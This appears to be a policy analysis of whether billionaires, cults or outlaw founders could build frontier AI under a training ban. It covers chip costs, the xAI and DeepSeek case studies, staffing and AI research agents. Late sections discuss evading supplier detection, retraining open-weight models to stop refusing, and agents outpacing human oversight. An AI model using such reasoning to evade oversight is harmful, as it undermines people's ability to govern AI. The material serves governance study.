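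Very few companies can relieve the shortage. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which comes from three companies. Memory was scarce throughout 2026. According to Epoch AI, it now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. A rich buyer could not avoid the memory shortage by paying for a new chip design, because the new chip would need memory too.

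Electricity also takes time, because the large grid connection, permits and equipment that a suitable site needs can take years to arrange. Anthropic used five separate projects partly because no single developer had enough sites ready. A private builder could buy land quickly but would then have to wait for power.

In November 2026, rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. It attributes the fall to higher borrowing costs, delays in building data centres to house the chips, and a new American export rule that left extra chips in the United States. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* adds that some developers may have reserved more capacity than they can use.

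This helps small buyers most. SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12. Musk confirmed the cut but said that prices were still rising for the large clusters that developers use to train big models. He had an interest in saying so because he was selling those clusters, but his remark fits the other evidence. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so many small rentals in different buildings are a poor substitute.

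November's fall in prices suggests that a ban on frontier training could also make chips cheaper. A single export rule left American suppliers with spare chips. A ban would stop some of the world's largest customers from training frontier models on theirs, and many of those chips could come onto the market. They might instead be used to serve existing models, which would keep prices up. Scarcity protects against private builders mainly while the big laboratories are competing for the same chips, so a restraint regime could not rely on it and would have to track the chips itself.

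### What each kind of builder could afford

A destructive group would struggle to afford more than the cheapest AI efforts. Aum was unusually rich for a violent sect, yet its largest weapons project cost, in today's money, about half of what MiniMax spent on research compute in one year. A poorer group could rent enough chips to adapt an existing open-weight model, but could not pay for the experiments needed to develop a new frontier model.

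A movement would gain more funding from one billionaire convert than from tens of thousands of ordinary members. Even with 100,000 members, each would have to give $23,000 to cover the $2.3 billion of research compute in the worked example. Aum had only about a tenth as many members in Japan.

A unilateralist who started from nothing under a ban could not easily borrow, rent openly or earn money from customers, so they would need about $3 billion in cash to buy the 100,000 H100s in the example, plus money for a building, power and staff. About 80 people could afford the chips if each could spend a tenth of their fortune. The chips would be enough to reproduce a 10^26 FLOP effort, which is probably some way behind the frontier of late 2026.

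Someone who already owned a data centre would need far less money. A one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to run, so an owner who kept going after a ban would avoid nearly all of the expense that stops other people. Very few individuals control a site of that size, so a government should find them easier to identify. But blocking only new purchases would not stop them, because they would already have what they needed.

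A lawful founder can go furthest because other people will help to pay. A few billion dollars is enough to start at the level of MiniMax or Z.ai. To reach the frontier, the founder must then persuade customers, lenders and chip suppliers to provide the rest, unless the founder is one of the twenty or so people who could pay for the whole effort alone.

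## Have rich individuals already built frontier laboratories?

Since 2023, two rich founders have built AI laboratories at or near the frontier. Elon Musk started xAI and raised tens of billions of dollars from investors and lenders. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek as an offshoot of his Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and took no outside investment for about three years. Both worked legally, so a good deal is known about who funded them.

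### xAI and Colossus

xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, within a year of its founding. It then built a data centre called Colossus in the shell of an existing factory near Memphis, Tennessee. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which covers xAI because Musk's rocket company took it over in February 2026, the first cluster of chips was running in 122 days. The first cluster at a second site, Colossus II, took 91 days.

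SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site. The comparison favours xAI, which started with an existing building and counted only the time to its first cluster. But xAI has also expanded quickly since then. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in mid-2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier.

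xAI built that quickly partly by breaking rules on generating electricity. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency found xAI running gas turbines in violation of federal law, and that the civil rights group NAACP sued over nearly 30 turbines without permits. xAI still planned to buy $2.8 billion of turbines over three years. A company with lawyers can keep building through a dispute like this, but a builder in hiding would need to avoid attracting a regulator or a lawsuit.

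Musk's AI business spent far more than it earned until the middle of 2026.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $2.6 billion | $1.3 billion | $15.8 billion |

These figures include the social network X, which xAI bought in March 2025 and which brought in most of the 2025 revenue. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that xAI's own revenue, excluding X's advertising, was running at about $500 million a year at the end of 2025.

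The operating loss also understates how much cash the business needed, because accountants spread the cost of chips and buildings over several years. Excluding this depreciation and the cost of paying staff in shares, the AI business lost about $1.2 billion in 2025. It also spent $12.7 billion on capital investment, so it needed roughly $14 billion in cash, before interest.

### A laboratory that rents chips to its rival

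In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, so the deal could bring SpaceX about $45 billion. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Google signed a similar deal in June.

Renting out chips soon brought in most of the AI revenue. SiliconANGLE put the new cloud contracts at $1.6 billion of the $2.56 billion total for April to June. These contracts account for nearly nine-tenths of the growth since the same period of 2025. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* overstated the share from chip rental when it reported that almost all the AI revenue came from it.

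In the next three months, AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.56 billion. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the rise to computing leases, the Grok models and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a coding tool. SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.8 billion but spent $19.6 billion on new equipment and buildings.

xAI's models are good but have not taken the lead. In August 2026, Tunguz, a technology investor, wrote that Grok 4.5 ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, and was within six points of the leader. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* described SpaceX as the company many people place fourth in AI, behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three have released stronger models since August, so Grok 4.5 has probably slipped.

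Within three years, money and fast construction had taken xAI from nothing to about fourth place. It rose no further, even though SpaceX believes it owns the largest AI training data centres in the world. The rental deals suggest that Musk had more chips than his own researchers could use profitably, but they may just reflect how much Anthropic was willing to pay during a shortage.

### How much of the money was Musk's?

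Most of the money for xAI came from other people, though on paper Musk could have paid for it himself. The company's $12.7 billion of capital spending in 2025 was about 1.5% of the $839 billion fortune that Forbes credited him with in 2026.

By January 2026, xAI had raised about $40 billion from five sales of preferred shares, which give their owners priority if a company is sold or closed. SpaceX lists these sales by round rather than by buyer, so Musk's own contribution is uncertain. The first round raised $1 billion, of which $250 million came from X. Its shares carried ten votes each, so it is the round Musk is most likely to have invested in. He could have contributed at most $750 million to that round, about 2% of the $40 billion, though he may also have bought shares later.

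xAI's later funding rounds brought in well-known investors. Associated Press' *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6 billion from Sequoia, Andreessen, and Saudi royals* (2024) covered the first large round. Sacra lists the Qatar Investment Authority, the asset manager Fidelity and Nvidia among the investors in the $20 billion round that closed in January 2026. The Saudi company HUMAIN invested $3 billion.

Musk's other companies also funded xAI. Fortune (2025) reported that SpaceX contributed $2 billion to its fundraising in summer 2025, and the share register in SpaceX's accounts matches that figure. Tesla, the carmaker Musk runs, committed about another $2 billion. Musk owned only about 20% of Tesla in November 2025, so most of that money belonged to other shareholders.

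After the merger, Musk could use the profits of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* describes Starlink as effectively subsidising xAI. The business that includes Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. This was enough to cover about two-thirds of the AI loss, which left nothing for the new data centres.

Debt made up much of the difference. SpaceX and its subsidiaries owed $29.1 billion at the end of March 2026. That month, SpaceX took out a $20 billion loan and used part of it to repay older debts of X and xAI, including xAI notes at 12.5% interest. The new loan's interest rate was a benchmark rate plus 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points. Lenders evidently trusted a company with rockets and satellites much more than an AI laboratory alone. In June, SpaceX borrowed another $25 billion by selling bonds.

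xAI also leases computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board. Three leases commit xAI to payments of about $20.2 billion over their lifetime, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees them. xAI could therefore use the machines long before it had earned the money to pay for them.

Musk would have struggled to spend his personal wealth this quickly. Gerut notes that Musk cannot sell any of his SpaceX shares until 2027, under an agreement he signed before the company went public. His fortune still helped because it came with control of several large companies and a record that investors trusted. Most billionaires have neither, and might find it much harder to raise $40 billion for a new laboratory.

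### DeepSeek before it had investors

DeepSeek is a better example of a founder paying for a laboratory. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used computers to choose investments, bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before ChatGPT started the chatbot boom. When Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, High-Flyer owned it and was its only funder. The money came from a profitable business Liang controlled, so he did not have to sell shares or explain his plans to investors.

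High-Flyer bought its A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022, and it kept them afterwards. A restraint regime that controlled only new sales would also leave existing chips with their owners.

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released R1, an open-weight model that nearly matched o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's market value briefly fell by 15%. In April 2026, DeepSeek released V4-Pro, a much larger model trained on more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

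Liang got DeepSeek this far without a fortune like Musk's. But High-Flyer never published a full account of its spending on DeepSeek, and the best-known figure for DeepSeek's costs covers only a small part of them.

### What the $5.6 million figure covers

The figure comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek's engineers used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia adapted to meet American export rules. They assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million.

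This is the cost of the final training run, including a small amount of post-training for V3. According to the report, it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the later work that turned V3 into R1.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would be about 57 days on that many chips. At the 2025 price of an H100, buying that many chips would have cost about $64 million, more than eleven times the quoted figure. Someone who could not rent chips openly would have to pay something closer to the purchase price.

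The experiments would add to this cost. If V3's final run took between 10% and 23% of DeepSeek's research compute, as final runs did at OpenAI and MiniMax, all of that compute would cost between about $24 million and $56 million at the same rental price. DeepSeek's share could be different, but any billionaire could afford a total in that range.

The V3 training run was also small by the standards of late 2026. It took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP run that would cost $225 million at the same rental rate. DeepSeek's model was very good for its cost in 2024, but the same run today would not produce a frontier model.

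### Why did DeepSeek start raising money?

In 2024, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (孔, 2026) contrasts this with his fundraising on a huge scale two years later.

DeepSeek closed its first round of outside funding in June 2026, raising about 51 billion yuan. Liang himself provided about 20 billion yuan, or $3 billion according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek reportedly raises $7.4B in funding at $50B+ valuation* (2026). The internet company Tencent provided 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates provided 5 billion. A state fund for the AI industry also took part.

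Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* that Liang's money came "out of his own pocket", which was unusual for a funding round of this kind. Bloomberg estimated his fortune at $16.7 billion before the round, according to Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. On that estimate, he put in about 18% of his fortune, which is useful evidence of how much cash a billionaire can raise. If other founders could do the same, far more of them could pay for a large project than if each could spend only a tenth of their wealth.

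The round also made Liang richer on paper, because the new investors paid a high price for their shares. Bloomberg's estimate of his fortune rose to $36 billion, well above its figures for Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Much of this wealth is in his DeepSeek stake, so he could not easily spend it on another laboratory.

Liang suspended a second funding round in July, partly because he was annoyed that comments attributed to him at an investor meeting had spread online. In the transcript, which Bloomberg could not verify, he reportedly discussed China's dependence on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States. The round later went ahead, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) reported in October that it had raised nearly twice its original target.

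Together, the two rounds raised about $22 billion. If Liang added nothing to the second, he provided about 13% of the total. DeepSeek's revenue from customers is small by comparison, at $400 million to $500 million a year according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Prepares for $71 Billion IPO Amid Rising Valuation* (2026).

Liang may still have been right about chips, despite all this fundraising. 孔 thinks Liang cares more about who the shareholders are than about the price they pay, and notes that they include companies involved in chips, electricity and computing capacity. One of the new investors is a fund linked to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Money from such investors may help DeepSeek get equipment that it could not simply order from Nvidia. But given the sums involved, it also seems that High-Flyer could no longer pay for everything DeepSeek wanted to do. Liang could fund a laboratory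 alone when a good model needed a couple of thousand chips, but he turned to outside investors as frontier models became more expensive.

### Can anyone overrule the founder?

Musk has kept control of SpaceX even though other people supplied most of xAI's money. Before the stock market listing, he had 85.1% of the votes and about half of the shares. Those shares include 1.3 billion that he can already vote but will keep only if SpaceX meets goals such as founding a colony of a million people on Mars.

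Musk's power comes from owning almost all of a special class of shares that carry ten votes each. Holders of this class choose just over half of the directors, and only a majority of their votes can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so in practice he would have to vote for his own dismissal. The Decoder notes that Alphabet, Meta and Ford also have shares with unequal votes, but that large pension funds in New York and California criticised SpaceX's version because it gives ordinary investors almost no say.

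Liang arranged his control differently. Most investors in DeepSeek's June round invested through a partnership he manages, so they do not vote on the company's decisions. China Money Network reports that these limited rights did not deter them. According to a source quoted by Jiang and Chen, Liang told investors at a meeting before the deal closed that DeepSeek would do anything that made its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

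This kind of control makes the unilateralist's curse worse. In an ordinary company, a founder who wanted to ignore warnings about a dangerous model would have to persuade a board that could fire the founder. At SpaceX, and probably at DeepSeek, one person's mistake could be enough for the work to go ahead. The same control would also let Musk or Liang halt the work if he decided it had become too dangerous, without asking investors who might want their money back.

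Founders have less power over people outside the company. Anthropic can leave Colossus with three months' notice, and SpaceX must repay its lenders. A government can close a data centre on its own territory without holding any votes in the company. A state fund owns part of DeepSeek, and the company needs official approval to list shares in Shanghai as planned. Liang may therefore have less freedom to defy a government than his control of DeepSeek suggests.

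### Other founders with their own laboratories

Three other projects show how loosely people use the term "founder-led".

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. On the strength of his reputation, the company raised about $3 billion from investors in its first year, even though it planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. A billionaire with no research record might not be able to raise billions without a product.

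Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, became joint chief executive of Project Prometheus, which appeared in late 2025 with $6.2 billion in funding, some of it his own. The company works on AI for engineering and manufacturing, so it is not competing directly to make the best general-purpose model.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up a superintelligence group in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, much as Musk controls SpaceX, but the group's money comes from an advertising business that belongs to millions of shareholders.

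In August 2026, Engadget named four companies as the leaders in AI, and Meta, Safe Superintelligence and Prometheus were not among them. That is a poor result for Meta, which had more money than xAI and started much earlier. It is weak evidence about Safe Superintelligence, because a company that does not release its models will not appear in rankings, however good the models are. Prometheus was less than a year old at the time.

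### Would either company have survived a ban?

xAI and DeepSeek prove that a rich founder can build a laboratory near the frontier within about three years by working openly. They don't prove that someone could do it in defiance of the law, because both companies depended on people who would probably refuse to help with a crime.

xAI would lose nearly everything. Nvidia sold it chips and bought its shares, banks lent it money, and Valor leased it equipment. Its largest known customer is another AI developer, which would be subject to the same ban. Between the start of 2025 and the middle of 2026, the AI business spent about $36 billion on equipment and buildings. Only about 60 people in the world own that much, even on paper. An outlaw might copy the 122-day construction schedule, but only after getting hold of the chips.

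DeepSeek's early years are more worrying. High-Flyer already had its chips, paid for the work from its own profits and answered to no outside investor. Suppose someone in that position ignored a ban and kept using 10,000 A100s. Each chip has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 25% utilisation the cluster would do about 7.8 × 10^17 FLOP per second. It could do a training run the size of V3's in about seven weeks. The 10^26 FLOP run would take about four years, even if the cluster ran no experiments.

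A private cluster of this kind would therefore not threaten the frontier at first, but it would become more dangerous as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, the four-year run would take about sixteen months after one year of progress and a little over five months after two years. High-Flyer's chips were several years old when DeepSeek became famous, so a regime could not assume old hardware was harmless.

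The calculation leaves out the engineers needed to use the chips. DeepSeek could hire engineers openly and publish its results under their names. A founder who continued after a ban would have to persuade their engineers to stay.

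## Could a private builder hire the people?

A private builder could need only a fairly small team. According to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*, DeepSeek named nearly 300 contributors to its V4 model in April 2026, ten of whom had already left. Press reports have put the company's total staff at 150 to 170, but that figure is probably old or excludes interns and others on the contributor list.

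### How many people does a frontier effort need?

The most important people are a much smaller group. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, found 356 authors across DeepSeek's seven main papers, 31 of whom appeared on all seven. That number is only a rough guide to the size of the core team, because it leaves out anyone who joined after the first paper.

OpenAI and Anthropic employ many times more. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. EconoTimes (2026) reported that Anthropic grew from roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026. But many of these people build products, sell them or support customers, and someone who wanted a model for private use wouldn't need that work done. Both companies were also much smaller when they made their earlier models. The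 Information reported that OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, the month before it released GPT-4, and that Anthropic began that year with 85.

| Group | Date | People |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek authors on all seven main papers | To April 2026 | 31 |
| All Anthropic staff | Start of 2023 | 85 |
| Contributors to DeepSeek's V4 | April 2026 | Nearly 300 |
| All OpenAI staff | February 2023 | 375 |
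| All OpenAI staff | March 2026 | About 4,500 |
| All Anthropic staff | September 2026 | About 5,300 |

Researchers are only part of any of these teams. In June 2026 DeepSeek advertised 33 kinds of job. Liu (2026), in *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*, sorts them into seven categories, including deep learning research, the software that runs the chips, maintenance of the machines, and decisions about training data. DeepSeek said it would at least double every department, so its managers evidently think the present team is too small for what they want to do next.

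Staff numbers also leave out contractors, such as the electricians who wire a data centre and the people paid to write or grade training examples. A lawful company can hire these workers through an agency, but someone working in secret would have to trust them or deceive them.

A reasonable guess is that a private builder needs a few dozen excellent researchers and engineers, and 200 to 300 people altogether.

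### What the papers leave out

Anyone can read DeepSeek's papers, but running a large training effort also takes tacit knowledge, much of it about dealing with hardware failures. Suppose each chip stops the run once every five years on average. A run on 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, would then stop about once a day. A run on 100,000 chips would stop about every 26 minutes. If engineers took 20 minutes to find each fault and restart from the last saved copy of the model, the small run would lose less than 2% of its time and the large one about three-quarters.

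The five years and the 20 minutes are illustrative figures, but they show why experience at one scale doesn't fully prepare a team for the next. Good engineers write software that detects a failing machine, switches to a spare and continues with little delay. A paper can describe that software in a paragraph without mentioning the hundreds of small fixes that made it work.

A run can also go wrong when every chip is working. The model's errors normally decrease during training, but sometimes they suddenly increase. Engineers then have to decide whether to wait for the model to recover, go back to an earlier copy, or change the settings. Bad decisions are expensive, because a day on 100,000 chips costs nearly $5 million at $2 per chip-hour.

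Choosing data takes similar judgement. Developers decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary writing to include, which sources to repeat and what to throw away. They may not learn whether they chose well until they have trained a model on the data. Companies rarely publish all the details of these choices.

Finally, researchers have to judge which ideas will still work in a much larger model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. A small team could do work like that in an ordinary office. But Scher adds that many ideas succeed in small tests and then scale poorly, and that the benefits of several of the most important methods change with scale. Small runs are less reliable for predicting how a new method will scale than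 an established one, so an inexperienced team would have to pay for larger tests or risk using an unproven method in the final run.

### How far has this knowledge spread?

People can learn these skills without working in an American laboratory. The Hoover researchers could trace the careers of 271 DeepSeek authors, and 145 had worked only at Chinese institutions, including ten of the 31 core authors. Publications must have helped them, but so did China's universities and its large AI industry, where they could learn from experienced colleagues. A cult that kept its members away from outsiders would have only the publications.

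People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek's Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* reports that Luo Fuli, who helped develop DeepSeek's V2, now leads the AI model team at the phone maker Xiaomi. Other DeepSeek researchers went to Tencent and ByteDance. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, notes that all seven of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020. A private builder who persuaded a similar group to move together would gain years of experience at once.

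The leading companies still know valuable things they haven't published. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, study how far AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has a commercial reason to be overcautious, so the redactions don't show how much the information would help a rival.

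People can pick up some of this knowledge quickly from experienced colleagues. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an investor's estimate that the median Anthropic employee has been there only about nine months. If that is right, one of the world's best laboratories relies heavily on newcomers. But those newcomers work with people who have trained several generations of models, and a new team in hiding would not have such colleagues.

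### What researchers cost

Anthropic's staff cost it an average of more than $100,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). That average covers everyone from office staff to senior researchers, so the best people cost much more. Guo Daya, who played a key part in DeepSeek's R1, reportedly moved to ByteDance for close to 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year.

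These prices are high but would not stop someone who could already afford the chips. Thirty people at $14 million each and another 270 at $1.2 million would cost about $744 million a year, roughly a third of the $2.3 billion of research compute behind a 10^26 FLOP run. The ratio is similar in Anthropic's own accounts. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company spent $3.15 billion on staff and $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

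The form of the pay is a bigger problem for an outlaw. Most of the recent growth in Anthropic's staff costs came from pay in shares, which rose by $1.9 billion over the year, while cash pay rose by $510 million. An outlaw would have to pay the whole sum in cash without attracting attention.

### What money fails to buy

Liang told investors in May 2026 that his team's stability "matters more than money or resources" and was DeepSeek's biggest risk.

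So far most of his people have stayed. Tech Buzz China counted 391 authors on 27 DeepSeek papers and found that only 25 had left, or 6.4%. This makes DeepSeek look a little more stable than it is, because the company has grown quickly and many of the authors have had little time to leave. Two of the 15 people who appeared most often on its earlier model papers had left, or 13%. That sample is too small to prove much, but rivals would naturally make their best offers to the people who matter most.

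DeepSeek recruits people by offering shares, a narrow focus on research and a patriotic mission, without trying to outbid everyone. Liang has described the mission by saying that China needs someone at the technological frontier. DeepSeek also offers recognition. When R1 became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, its authors became famous in their field. To keep his staff, Liang also made investors agree not to poach them or fund companies that they left to start.

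A secret laboratory could offer its researchers a mission, but they could not publish, speak at conferences or put the work on a CV, and they might have to lie to their families about it for years.

### Founders, outlaws and cults

A lawful founder can compete for staff, as Musk and Liang did. A founder without a reputation in AI can start by hiring one researcher whom others want to work with.

A private builder who defies a ban has to pay people enough to make up for the risk of prison. Consider a researcher who earns $1.2 million a year and expects a 20% chance of ten years in prison. The expected loss of earnings is $2.4 million, and most people would want far more than that to risk their freedom. Even so, paying 300 people $10 million each would cost $3 billion, about the same as the 100,000 chips. A few dozen billionaires could afford that. Finding people who would accept would be harder,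 and some of those who did would be reckless or dishonest, and so poorly suited to handling a dangerous system.

Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If 10,000 people worldwide now have the skills, and the number willing to work falls in the same proportion, between 100 and 1,000 would carry on. If only 100 did, an outlaw who needed a team of 300 could not fill it even by hiring all of them. If 1,000 did, the outlaw would have to recruit 30% of them without approaching anyone who might go to the police.

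A ban would also make some researchers easier to recruit, because it would end their current work. Their shares would probably lose value, and a few might resent governments for stopping what they saw as their life's work. Most would still have good legal choices, since companies could keep running existing models and other industries want good programmers. But an illegal builder would no longer compete with the frontier laboratories on pay for the same kind of research.

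The person best placed to break the ban is therefore a founder who already has a team when it begins. The staff know one another and know how their own system works. If 270 people left a 300-person laboratory, the 30 who stayed would be about as many as DeepSeek's core authors. They might lack someone essential, such as the only engineer who understood the network, but they would be far ahead of any group that had to start by recruiting strangers.

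A cult would start at a much greater disadvantage. If 20,000 people in the world can advance frontier AI, that is one person in 400,000. A cult of 10,000 people drawn at random would be unlikely to include even one of them. Even if it attracted such people at 100 times the normal rate, it could expect only two or three. It would have many more ordinary programmers. Scher's widest estimate of the relevant workforce, which includes all software engineers and the staff of AI chip companies, is tens of millions. If there are 20 million such people in the world, a cult of 10,000 drawn at random could expect about 25.

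Like Aum's young scientists, those programmers could read the published papers, practise on a small scale and improve over several years. Scher expects ideologically motivated researchers with few resources to make progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a completely new approach.

A movement that began among AI researchers would not have this problem. Accelerationist and successionist ideas already have followers in technology, so a group that sincerely held them could include experts from the beginning. Thirty converts inside the large laboratories would help such a group more than 10,000 followers elsewhere. But those 30 would have to be willing to break the law, which takes far more commitment than agreeing with an essay about the future of intelligence.

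### Could AI do the work instead?

All of this assumes that people do most of the research, which is becoming less true. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Mink's *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* reports that OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every day worked by a person in its research operation. The company aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

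The agents are much better at some jobs than others. In newer measurements that OpenAI published in November, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They scored 79% on checking training runs, which is part of the practical skill that a new team would lack. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models efficiently. OpenAI said people were still central to its research.

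Anthropic found that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, on standard economic assumptions, the increase still implied that coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

In a longer study, METR examined whether all this made the models improve faster. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and compared recent models with those released between March 2024 and October 2025. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, the models would be improving at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without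 AI's help.

METR's estimate is uncertain. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. The trend is clearer than its exact speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. One forecast quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures to predict that the company's models will lead its research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

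The companies with the best agents are still hiring quickly. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold while its models took over most of the coding. But Anthropic is trying to stay ahead of its rivals and serve a fast-growing number of customers, so its hiring doesn't show that automation fails to replace people. A private builder under a ban might only want to match what others had already achieved, and could use the agents to do it with fewer people.

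AI agents could greatly reduce the number of people needed. If agents did half the work, a team of 300 could shrink to 150. If they did nine-tenths, it could shrink to 30, few enough for a leader to choose each person carefully. Agents can't yet do that much, since completing 46% of a set of tasks is much easier than doing 46% of a laboratory's work. The remaining work would also be the hardest to staff, because it would consist mostly of judgements about what to try and when to stop.

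A private builder could afford the agents. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run them. At that rate, agents for 300 people would cost about $45 million over 250 working days. Some of OpenAI's heaviest users spend $23,000 a day, and agents for 30 people at that rate would cost about $173 million over the same period.

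### Rented agents and downloaded ones

The best agents belong to a few companies, which keep their strongest models for their own staff and rent out the rest. A private builder who rents models therefore depends on a supplier that can refuse service or notice what the builder is doing. Suppliers have started to control access more tightly. In November, OpenAI began requiring approval for services that offer direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes.

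Their control is far from complete. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic told investors 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Its revenue in that period was about $33 billion, so these customers paid it about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic can evidently detect a lot of misuse, because it could produce the estimate. But it noticed too late to avoid taking the money, and the figure cannot include customers it never caught.

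A private builder could also hide fairly easily while AI research is legal, because its requests would look like those of thousands of ordinary software companies. Under a ban, a request to design a large training run would stand out much more, and suppliers would have a legal reason to look for such requests.

A private builder who used an open-weight model wouldn't need a supplier. Anyone can download one, run it on their own chips and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and no company can take it back. These models trail the best closed ones by some months, so avoiding rented agents would mainly mean waiting that long. If an open-weight model matched OpenAI's research intern in 2027, a ban that began in 2028 would come too late to keep that ability from private builders. They would have to run the agents on chips they could otherwise use for training, which matters more to someone with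 a small hidden cluster than to a large company.

An open-weight model would also lack the leading companies' unpublished methods. Its agents could try to rediscover them by experiment, but promising ideas would still need large tests, so a builder who used agents to make up for some of the missing experienced people would need more chips.

Replacing staff with agents would make a project easier to hide and harder to supervise. Anthropic, which has more than 5,000 employees, warned investors that human reviewers may not be able to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems. Thirty people secretly directing thousands of agents would be much less likely to notice an agent doing something it shouldn't.

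## Could they get there without paying frontier prices?

A private builder who cannot afford a frontier training effort could download a model that somebody else has trained, imitate it by training on its answers, or steal it. The builder could also wait, because the cost of training a model of any given ability falls every year. Each option would cost far less than the roughly $10 billion of compute behind a frontier effort in late 2026, but all except theft normally lead to a model some way behind the best.

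### Starting from an open-weight model

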